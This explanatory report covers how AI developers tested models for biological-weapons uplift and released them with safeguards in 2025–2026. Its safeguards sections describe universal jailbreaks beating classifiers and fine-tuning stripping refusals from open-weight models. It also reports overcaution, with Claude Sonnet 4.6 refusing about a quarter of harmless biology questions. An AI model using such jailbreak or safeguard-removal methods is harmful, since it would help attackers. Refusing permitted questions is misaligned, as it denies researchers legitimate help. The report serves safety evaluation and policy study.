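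The higher cut-off, 5 times, could not have identified a dangerous model in this trial. The groups without a model averaged about 25%, and nobody could score more than 100%, so even perfect plans from every assisted participant would have scored only about 4 times as high. Anthropic had taken the cut-offs from an analysis of what a real-world trial would show, and adopted them for the paper exercise to be cautious. That makes sense for the lower cut-off, because a model may improve a plan more than it improves an attacker's chances of carrying it out.

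The results also depended on the marking scheme, which Deloitte revised between the two rounds. Under the new version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift fell from about 2.1 times to 1.53. That drop is larger than the gap between 1.53 and Sonnet 4's 1.70, but Anthropic kept its cut-offs at 2.8 and 5. Because of the revision, the first two rows of the table cannot be compared directly with the last two.

Anthropic also did not repeat the human trial on the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it released. It had run the trial on earlier versions, and it checked that the released version's scores on automated tests fell within the range of theirs. This shortcut is reasonable when a trial takes days and a model changes weekly, but it assumes that versions with similar test scores would give people similar help.

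Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well in the trial as an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already available to the public. If the company had concluded that the new model was too dangerous for its existing safeguards, it would have had to consider whether the older one was too, because delaying only the new model would not have removed the risk.

### Ruling out and ruling in

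A developer rules a danger in when it shows that a model has reached the threshold, but many results neither rule a danger in nor rule it out. Anthropic allowed for such results in one of its automated tests, in which the model worked through a long series of virology tasks using software tools. A score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 ability, a score above 80% would rule it in, and a score in between would call for more evidence.

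Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%. Opus 4 scored 83% on one such series, counting the best of five attempts, and 72% on another that Anthropic scored slightly differently. Other evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte questioned the model over three days and saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than human experts, well short of the 27 Anthropic had set as its threshold. Anthropic did not treat any single result as decisive.

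A developer that combines so many kinds of evidence by judgement needs to decide in advance what to do when that judgement is uncertain. The planning trial shows why such uncertainty is so common. Its groups were too small to give a precise answer.

Suppose a company runs a trial with two groups of nine people. The group with only the internet averages 25 points out of 100, and the group with the model averages 50. The standard deviation in each group is 20 points, which means a typical person scores roughly 20 points above or below the group's average.

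The observed gain is 25 points, but a different 18 people would have produced a different number. The standard error describes how much the gain would typically vary if the company repeated the trial. Here it is 20 × √(1/9 + 1/9), or about 9.4 points. For groups this small, the margin for a 95% interval is 2.12 times the standard error, or about 20 points. The results are therefore compatible with a true gain of about 5 to 45 points.

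The company can be fairly confident that the model helps, because the whole interval is above zero. But if it had set its cut-off at a gain of 30 points, the trial could not show whether the model exceeded it, because the true gain could be well below or well above 30.

Expressing the result as a ratio makes it even less precise, because the internet-only group's average is also an estimate. In the example, people with the model scored twice as high, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 4.7, with Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8 in the middle. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many participants, so the company would need about 125 people in each group to reduce the margin on the gain from 20 points to 5.

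The invented numbers are close to some of Anthropic's. Anthropic reported an average of 50% ± 21% for the Sepal participants who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but did not explain in its description of the trial whether the 21% is a standard deviation.

A company could choose to rule the danger out only if the whole interval were below the lower cut-off, and to rule it in only if the whole interval were above the upper one. In both system cards, Anthropic instead compared the average ratios with its cut-offs and then weighed them alongside the other evidence. Requiring the whole interval to be below 2.8 would be much stricter, and a trial with nine people in each group would rarely meet that standard unless the model gave very little help.

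The effect of a small sample therefore depends on what the developer has to prove. The 2024 studies looked for convincing evidence that a model helped. A small study will often fail to find it even when the model does help, and a developer may then feel free to release the model. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the developer has to show convincingly that the model does *not* help too much. A small study will often fail to show that, so the developer, who is able to improve the evidence, must either add safeguards or pay for a larger trial.

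The argument against such a strict rule is that it can require safeguards for harmless models, and the company may spend months preparing them. Whether that is worse than releasing a dangerous model with too few safeguards depends on how likely and how severe an attack would be.

### From planning to the laboratory

Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot used fairly basic protocols and was far too small to determine whether a beginner could do the practical work that planning trials don't test. In September 2025, Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

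In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a much larger laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had just the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly four people with models finished and five without.

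So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. From results on individual tasks, the researchers also estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range covers everything from cutting novices' chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

A small benefit on each task could also add up. If the tasks were independent, multiplying the chance of success on each of two tasks by 1.4 would nearly double the chance of completing both. The completion figures show no sign of this, but they come from about nine people.

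The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, since almost everyone failed to finish, with or without help. The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no dangerous uplift, because an attack needs only one person or group to succeed, and some participants may have gained far more than the average.

The laboratory result also contrasts with the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based biology tasks. Helping someone answer a question correctly on a screen seems much easier than helping them make a procedure work by hand. A developer that relied only on the computer-based tasks might overestimate the immediate danger from beginners.

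The laboratory evidence is also limited because it arrived late. Anthropic could run a planning trial in days and use the results to decide about a specific model. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 but published in February 2026, when developers were already deciding about newer ones.

Some evidence suggests that the help has improved, at least on paper. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes another virology uplift trial. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's 2026 exercises with expert teams on novel weapons address a different threshold, because those participants already have the skills that a novice lacks.

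### Tests that models have outgrown

Claude models overtook virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting test that the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed and shares with leading AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Its questions combine text and images. In the hardest version, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct answer and no incorrect ones.

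Human experts averaged 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above that average in February 2025, and by 2026 Opus 4.6 had scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview 57.4%.

Anthropic changed its cut-off for this test within a few months. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the cut-off was consistent expert-level performance across all the subfields, which would show broader knowledge than any individual expert has. For Opus 4, a model only had to match the experts' average to reach it. By then Anthropic considered the test saturated, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above that average.

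*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a June 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that models had saturated most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology, but named the Virology Capabilities Test as an exception. Epoch AI considered how close models came to a perfect score, while Anthropic considered whether they had passed human experts. The test is still useful for tracking progress because it can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but a developer that uses the experts' average as its cut-off can no longer use it to rule out a danger.

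The same thing has happened with the longer tasks that models carry out using software tools. Anthropic's rule-in threshold for its virology series was 80%, and by 2026 the models in the Mythos Preview comparison scored between 79% and 100%. These scores alone do not show what a novice could do with the models' help.

Developers therefore have to rely more on human trials, which few had run. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared seven companies in July 2025, it credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. It listed none for OpenAI, even though OpenAI had published its 100-person study of GPT-4 the year before. If a company has no recent trial and its model already outscores experts on the standard tests, it has little except its red-teamers' judgement to support the argument that the model is safe to release without stronger safeguards.

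## May to August 2025: release with safeguards when danger could not be ruled out

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next flagship model before knowing whether that model would need them. It first used them on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. By early August, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also released models with extra protection against biological misuse. None of the three companies said that its model had definitely reached a dangerous level, but each relied on safeguards in case it had.

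### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic was still using its October 2024 CBRN threshold, which concerned significant help to people with a basic technical background. To judge whether a model has reached it, the company imagines an attacker who has money and up to a year but starts without specialist knowledge, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

Opus 4 had scored below Anthropic's cut-off in the planning trial, but other results were more worrying. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests related to CBRN weapons. Some outside red-teamers also told Anthropic that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, had improved less, and Anthropic released it the same day under ASL-2.

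In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, TIME's Perrigo quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out." Anthropic planned to keep testing Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2 if it turned out less capable than feared. The company also checked the model against its next CBRN threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, and concluded that it did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections.

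Anthropic published two long documents about the new protections when it released the model. Its policy also committed it to notifying a US government body whenever a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2.

### ChatGPT agent

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats. It said it might have to delay a model, limit who could use it or turn off some features to reduce the risks enough for release.

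The company had already added early versions of its planned safeguards to models it rated below High, such as o3. This gave it time to improve the software and fix problems in how its staff reviewed suspicious conversations.

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, use software and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product the company had rated High for biological risk. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach." Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the model appeared more dangerous than its predecessors on certain safety tests. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, SecureBio also tested the model.

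In August, OpenAI gave the same rating, for the same reason, to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its new GPT-5 family. The company could argue that earlier models were safe because they were not capable enough to give a novice much help. Once it treated a model as High, it had to argue instead that its safeguards would stop people from getting that help.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4

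Google DeepMind's threshold covered models that could significantly help an attacker with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. The company also set a lower alert level to give itself time to respond before a model reached the threshold. On 1 August it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer working through hard problems, to subscribers to its most expensive plan. Google reported in the model card, its name for a system card, that Deep Think had enough knowledge of some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert level. The company had not established whether the model had also reached the threshold, and it added protections as a precaution.

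An alert result is a weaker finding than being unable to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, since it may mean only that the model is getting close. Google later placed Gemini 3 Pro at the alert level but below the threshold, again with precautionary protections, according to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results at the time. It released a model card on 20 August. The card showed that Grok 4 scored far above human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons.

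For six weeks, the public could use Grok 4, a model that outscored virologists, but outsiders could not learn from xAI's documents what the tests had found or how the company had responded. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published at least their conclusion when they released their models. xAI's late publication does not prove that its safeguards for Grok 4 were poor.

### How the layers of protection work

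Anthropic and OpenAI both use several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. The first is refusal training, which teaches OpenAI's models to refuse openly dangerous requests. For the many questions with both good and bad uses, the models give a general explanation but leave out step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory problems. An expert can still use such an answer, but it should be too general for a novice to follow.

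Users can sometimes get around refusal training with a jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that gets a model to disregard its training. A universal jailbreak works on almost any question in a subject. Anthropic says in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that many effective universal jailbreaks were publicly known and worked on most AI models of the time.

Classifiers add a safeguard that does not depend on the main model refusing. Anthropic described three kinds of use: prohibited, possibly acceptable but close to the danger, and clearly acceptable. It had a language model write many example requests and answers of each kind, and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers check both the user's requests and the model's answers. If a user disguises a request well enough to get it past the classifiers, they may still block the answer, because it has to contain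 the dangerous information to be useful.

At first, Anthropic's classifiers covered only part of the field of biological weapons. Kaplan told TIME that the company was targeting the most destructive weapons, such as those that could cause a pandemic, rather than every weapon that might kill people. A narrower filter blocks fewer legitimate questions. Anthropic also exempts some customers from the classifiers after checking that they are legitimate organisations with adequate security and a record of following its rules.

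Both companies review conversations afterwards. A classifier that runs during a conversation has to be fast and use little compute, while later review can use slower and more accurate models. Later review can reveal a jailbreak the company did not know about, though only after the model has answered. At OpenAI, a blocked answer also triggers an automated review, and a person looks at the case if necessary. The company can then suspend the account, investigate the user and, in the worst cases, tell the police. Anthropic removes users who persistently try to jailbreak its models.

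Both also run bug bounties, which pay people to report weaknesses. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past its classifiers on CBRN questions. By the time it released Opus 4, one researcher had earned $25,000, and Anthropic had fixed the weakness they reported. The company also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

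When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations of it and train a new classifier on them. In one experiment, the company trained a classifier on the earlier half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, though putting it into use could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions, with the rate rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

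The last layer protects the model's weights, because anyone who stole them would avoid all the other layers. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls in its announcement. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

Anthropic has also started to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are large, copying them slowly would give the security team time to notice and stop the transfer. At 10 megabytes a second, a terabyte would take more than a day to copy. In May 2025, 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range it expected ASL-3 to require.

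### Anthropic's case that the safeguards were enough

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. The policy did not define how much misuse would be too much. Anthropic considered a numerical target unworkable because nobody has good statistics on AI-assisted weapons. It therefore aimed to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals with CBRN weapons and put significant obstacles in their way. It acknowledged that a stricter reading of the policy was possible.

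Its argument has four steps:

1. A novice trying to build a weapon would need detailed help over weeks or months, with dozens of questions.
2. To get this from a protected model, the novice would need a universal jailbreak that still produced good answers.
3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find.
4. If one became public, Anthropic would probably notice and fix it quickly.

Most of the published evidence concerns the third step. Anthropic had invited the public to attack an earlier set of classifiers trained to block questions about chemical weapons. To succeed, a participant had to get good answers to eight such questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

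Those hours came from skilled people who could see how a grader had scored each answer. One question took at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice attacker would have no such grader and might not recognise a wrong answer. But 50 hours is only a little over a week of full-time work, and one skilled person could publish a jailbreak for everyone else to use, so Anthropic's case depends heavily on fixing jailbreaks quickly.

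The tests were also run on a different system from the one Anthropic released with Opus 4. The released classifiers were smaller, were designed to block fewer harmless questions, and dealt with biology rather than chemistry. Anthropic conceded that they might be easier to beat. In automated tests, they caught 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from the company's bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This result is reassuring about known attacks, but attackers may invent new kinds.

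For the second step, a jailbreak must leave the model's answers usable, and Anthropic found that many did not. Graders in the public challenge counted the important details in each answer. Successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. The jailbreaks might have scored higher if participants had not moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unprotected model's.

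Anthropic also tested one expert red-teamer's jailbreak in a planning trial. It divided 24 novices with a technical education but no experience in biology into three groups of eight. One group had only the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a protected model with a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. The groups were again small, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade a model's answers as much.

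The first and last steps rely most on judgement. Anthropic expected, from experience rather than calculation, that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. Over a two-month project, that could still mean 6 to 12 days of access. Waiting a week for the next working jailbreak would be a serious obstacle for a novice who needs advice every time something goes wrong, but a minor one for a novice who can save up questions and ask them all in one day.

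Anthropic admitted that it could not be confident about this, because a novice might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone. The company provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis because it assumed that someone with months to spend would benefit much more from repeated advice. But in its planning trial, Opus 4 had greatly improved participants' plans within two days. This suggests that even brief access could help a good deal, though it doesn't refute Anthropic's assumption, since someone would still have to carry out the plan.

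Outsiders can't check the first step because Anthropic kept the details of the attacks it considered most likely out of the public version. It had worked out those details with specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, and feared that publishing them would encourage attempts. Readers can examine how hard the classifiers are to beat, but they have to trust the company and its advisers about which attacks are most likely.

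### Does "precautionary" avoid the question?

Critics objected to how Anthropic and OpenAI described their decisions. They argued that a company that adds safeguards "as a precaution" gets credit for being careful without having to say that its model is dangerous, and can still remove the safeguards later.

The wording can affect whether a company has kept its promises. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued on the day of the release that the company had abandoned this promise. Anthropic replied that it had since revised the 2023 policy and that the current one set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered tests for whether a model was approaching ASL-4, and that the new policy included no such tests.

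A reader of Obsolete's article asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise, since it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. By that reasoning, a company could put off a promise indefinitely by never reaching a conclusion about its model. Anthropic did not need this argument, because in March 2025 it had dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests and recorded the decision in the policy's list of changes. But few people read such lists, and a promise is worth less if the company can withdraw it shortly before it is due.

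The argument for adding safeguards before danger is proven is that proof takes time. Anthropic noted that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to establish which side it is on. A rule that required proof before stronger safeguards would leave the model with weaker protection during that period or keep it off the market. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same.

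The critics are right that "precautionary" makes Anthropic's decision sound more voluntary than it was. The policy's rule on doubtful results required ASL-3 once Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's vague wording made no difference to the safeguards that users of Opus 4 faced, but it creates a problem for people outside the company. A government deciding how urgently to improve the screening of DNA orders, for example, would want to know whether a model is dangerous or merely hard to assess. In May 2025, Anthropic could not have said which was true of Opus 4. A company can reasonably say "we don't know" at release, but it should then finish the testing and publish the answer.

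### The security standard that changed eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic put into effect version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to protect the model's weights from. Until then, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded from that list were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

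Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has permanent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. Employees without such access are "basic" insiders, and the company still had to protect the weights from them.

Anthropic gave two reasons. It thought novices were dangerous mainly if large numbers of them could use an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the overall risk.

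Critics doubted that the change was small, because Anthropic had not said what share of its staff could request access or exactly which systems counted. The standard still covered organised criminals, who often break into companies through an employee's account. A company that doesn't have to protect the weights from a dishonest employee with access may also struggle to stop a criminal who has stolen that employee's login. Critics also suspected from the timing that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard and had lowered it to release the model.

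The timing alone does not show that Anthropic broke its policy. If the company needed ASL-3 security before it was ready, the policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Some of its new controls, such as requiring a second person's approval, would also hinder a dishonest employee, and it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. But only Anthropic knew how well its security matched the old wording. And as Perrigo pointed out, breaking the policy carried no outside penalty.

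Anthropic's first reason also depends on whether a thief keeps the weights, which adds one dangerous user, or publishes them, which gives everyone an unprotected model. Anthropic says it fears that second situation most. In its safeguards report, the company judged publication unlikely, partly because it expected to find out and have the copy shut down. That may work if the copy runs on one public website, but is much less likely to work once many people have downloaded the files.

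### Putting the same questions to every model

Each company had judged its safeguards by its own standard. In 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a common standard for biological safeguards. SecureBio, which had advised Anthropic and tested ChatGPT agent, separately developed BioTIER, a set of questions for comparing how different models respond.

Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 questions. Models should not answer 398 of them for general users, though they should answer some of these for verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless, but many are close to a dangerous subject, so a crude filter would block them. Marshall and colleagues put each question to 52 models ten times and recorded whether each response gave the substance of the requested information.

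The share of dangerous questions that models refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out on the same day in May 2025, but only Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 refused slightly more than 90% of the questions, while Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. The models differ in other ways, but this is good evidence that the extra safeguards blocked many requests that refusal training alone would have let through.

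GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash refused only about one in ten, and the later Gemini 3 models refused roughly half. Marshall and colleagues did not test Deep Think, the Gemini 2.5 model that had triggered Google's alert.

The strictest models also refused harmless questions most often. Most models answered more than 98% of these questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Most of the harmless questions it refused were close to a dangerous subject, so an ordinary biology student would rarely run into a refusal, but someone who studies biosafety might often.

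The researchers repeated the test on four leading models on 2 July 2026, a few weeks after the first round:

| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first test | Dangerous questions refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini improved because Google had begun blocking answers to dangerous requests, and it still answered nearly all the harmless questions. Stronger safeguards therefore don't have to make a model much less useful. A system card describes the safeguards on the day of release, so it can quickly become out of date when they change, and a company can weaken them without publishing anything.

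BioTIER's questions are direct, with no attempt to jailbreak the models, and the graders did not check whether the answers were correct. It therefore measures something different from what Anthropic's safeguards report set out to show. A skilled attacker might still get dangerous answers from a model that refuses 95% of direct questions, and a model that answers most of them might be too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous subject, which the researchers did not name publicly. That subject also accounted for over 40% of the answers that even the four strictest Claude models should have refused to give.

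An attacker refused by one model can also try another. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions on its own, and adding more models barely increased the total. Many of the other models that refused least were also open-weight. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones in ability. If that is right, the safeguards on a model like Opus 4 mainly delay attackers until they can download an equally capable model.

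## Since August 2025: releasing open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the classifiers, conversation reviews and account bans that Anthropic and OpenAI relied on in the summer of 2025. The model keeps its refusal training, but users can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If the developer later finds it misjudged the danger, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

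The developer of an open model cannot rely on safeguards to justify the release and has to show that the model would not be too dangerous even after an attacker modified it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers had usually reported how often the released version of an open model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about how a modified version would behave. The researchers work at OpenAI, which was preparing its own open release.

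### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Less than three weeks earlier, it had treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk and released it with safeguards. It could not release gpt-oss that way, so it needed evidence that the model was below High.

The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b fell below OpenAI's thresholds for High capability. To estimate the worst case, Wallace and colleagues made a copy that almost never refused requests and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the modified copy and described its training only in general terms.

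The researchers compared the modified copy with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. The two performed about equally well on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this training.

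This comparison is only as reassuring as OpenAI's judgement of o3. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) describes o3 as close to the High threshold, since it had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The results in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) show a similar pattern for all the models it compared, including o3 and the modified gpt-oss:

| What the test measures | Human experts' scores | Models' scores |
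|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Average expert: 40% | All above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; experts' consensus: 80% | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Median expert: 42%; experts' consensus: 54% | All below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% | All below |

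The models' clearest weakness was finding errors in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI's conclusion depended heavily on those tests. It also depended on which experts the models were compared with, because in the table's second row every model did better than a strong individual expert but none did better than the experts' consensus.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not tell METR what they were. Outsiders could therefore see the models' scores but not check whether those scores justified the rating.

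Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations on OpenAI's method before the release. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it gave the modified model more relevant training data and added the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers the model could not have seen online.

A reviewer suggested that OpenAI drop the test on published procedures from its criteria because it covered real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that removing the test would leave a major gap. But it was also the only one of the original four tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Without it, OpenAI would have had a weaker case for keeping either model below High, though both also fell short on the new test.

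As a reviewer, METR could recommend better ways to measure the model's abilities, provided OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days, but it did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI's estimate, based on an imagined attacker, also left out some realistic dangers. For example, it did not cover the possibility that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which would give attackers a much better starting point.

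OpenAI later adapted gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models for classifying content. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* applies the earlier worst-case estimate to the new models because their training added no biological or cybersecurity data. That is a sensible shortcut for a small change, but it would not work for the start-up's model.

### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

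A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous biology. Someone who downloads the model can remove its refusals, but doing so doesn't give it knowledge it never learned.

OpenAI tried a mild form of data filtering with gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous biosecurity text and roughly halved the training data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, so the reduction had little effect. The researchers did find it encouraging that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology data.

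*Deep Ignorance* (2025), which appeared the same month, reports much better results from stricter filtering. The researchers removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, trained small models from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had added protections after training, and filtering left them about as good at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone provided it, for instance through a search tool.

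The two results are compatible. A model trained on half as much biology can still learn most of the same facts, because the same fact usually appears in many places. Filtering has to remove nearly all the dangerous material to make a large difference, but removing more raises the risk of losing something that legitimate researchers need.

Developers have also filtered the training data of models that learn from DNA instead of text. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released the open model Evo 2 in 2025. It trained the model on genomes from across the living world but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. As a result, Evo 2 performed poorly on those viruses. Other researchers later recovered some of the missing ability by training it further on viral data.

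Researchers are trying to make such restrictions harder to undo. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a way to alter an open genomic model's weights so that common fine-tuning methods recover less of its restricted knowledge of virology, without changing its ordinary performance. According to the review, fine-tuning has already recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents from open models.

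Better AI may also help people undo the filtering. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI systems may help users recreate abilities that a developer deliberately left out, or find other tools that do the same job. A safeguard that would take an attacker months of expert work to undo today may take much less once an AI agent can do part of the work. One forum post about this worry is titled *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. Steph Guerra of RAND also considers it unclear whether anyone will build tamper-resistant safeguards, though she points out that closed models are not tamper-proof either.

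### Capable models, uneven testing

Guerra's team at RAND found that stripping the safeguards from open-weight models was cheap and that the models' abilities were "quite comparable" to those of the leading models. Guerra therefore thought many capable actors could obtain a powerful model that no longer refused harmful requests, though she stressed that information is only a small step towards an attack.

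In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that an evaluation had placed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in capability but far behind it on safety.

Few developers of open models test them in the way these findings call for. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches to evaluating open models and reviewed 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

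A developer could run the usual biology tests on its model as released and still fall short of what Paskov and colleagues recommend, so the review's finding doesn't mean that most developers skipped biological testing. The review also ended before the release of newer models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so it doesn't cover how their developers tested them.

Open weights make it easier for outsiders to fill the gap, because they can test a model without asking its developer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has published an evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, and SecureBio was able to include many open models in BioTIER. But these tests usually happen after release. Outsiders can then use the results to warn DNA companies and health agencies about what attackers now have, but it is too late to persuade the developer to wait.

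There is also no agreed standard for how safe a model has to be before a developer publishes its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that practices differ widely between developers and between countries. It proposes several levels of openness, with each model's level depending on a rigorous risk assessment.

### Marginal risk, one release at a time

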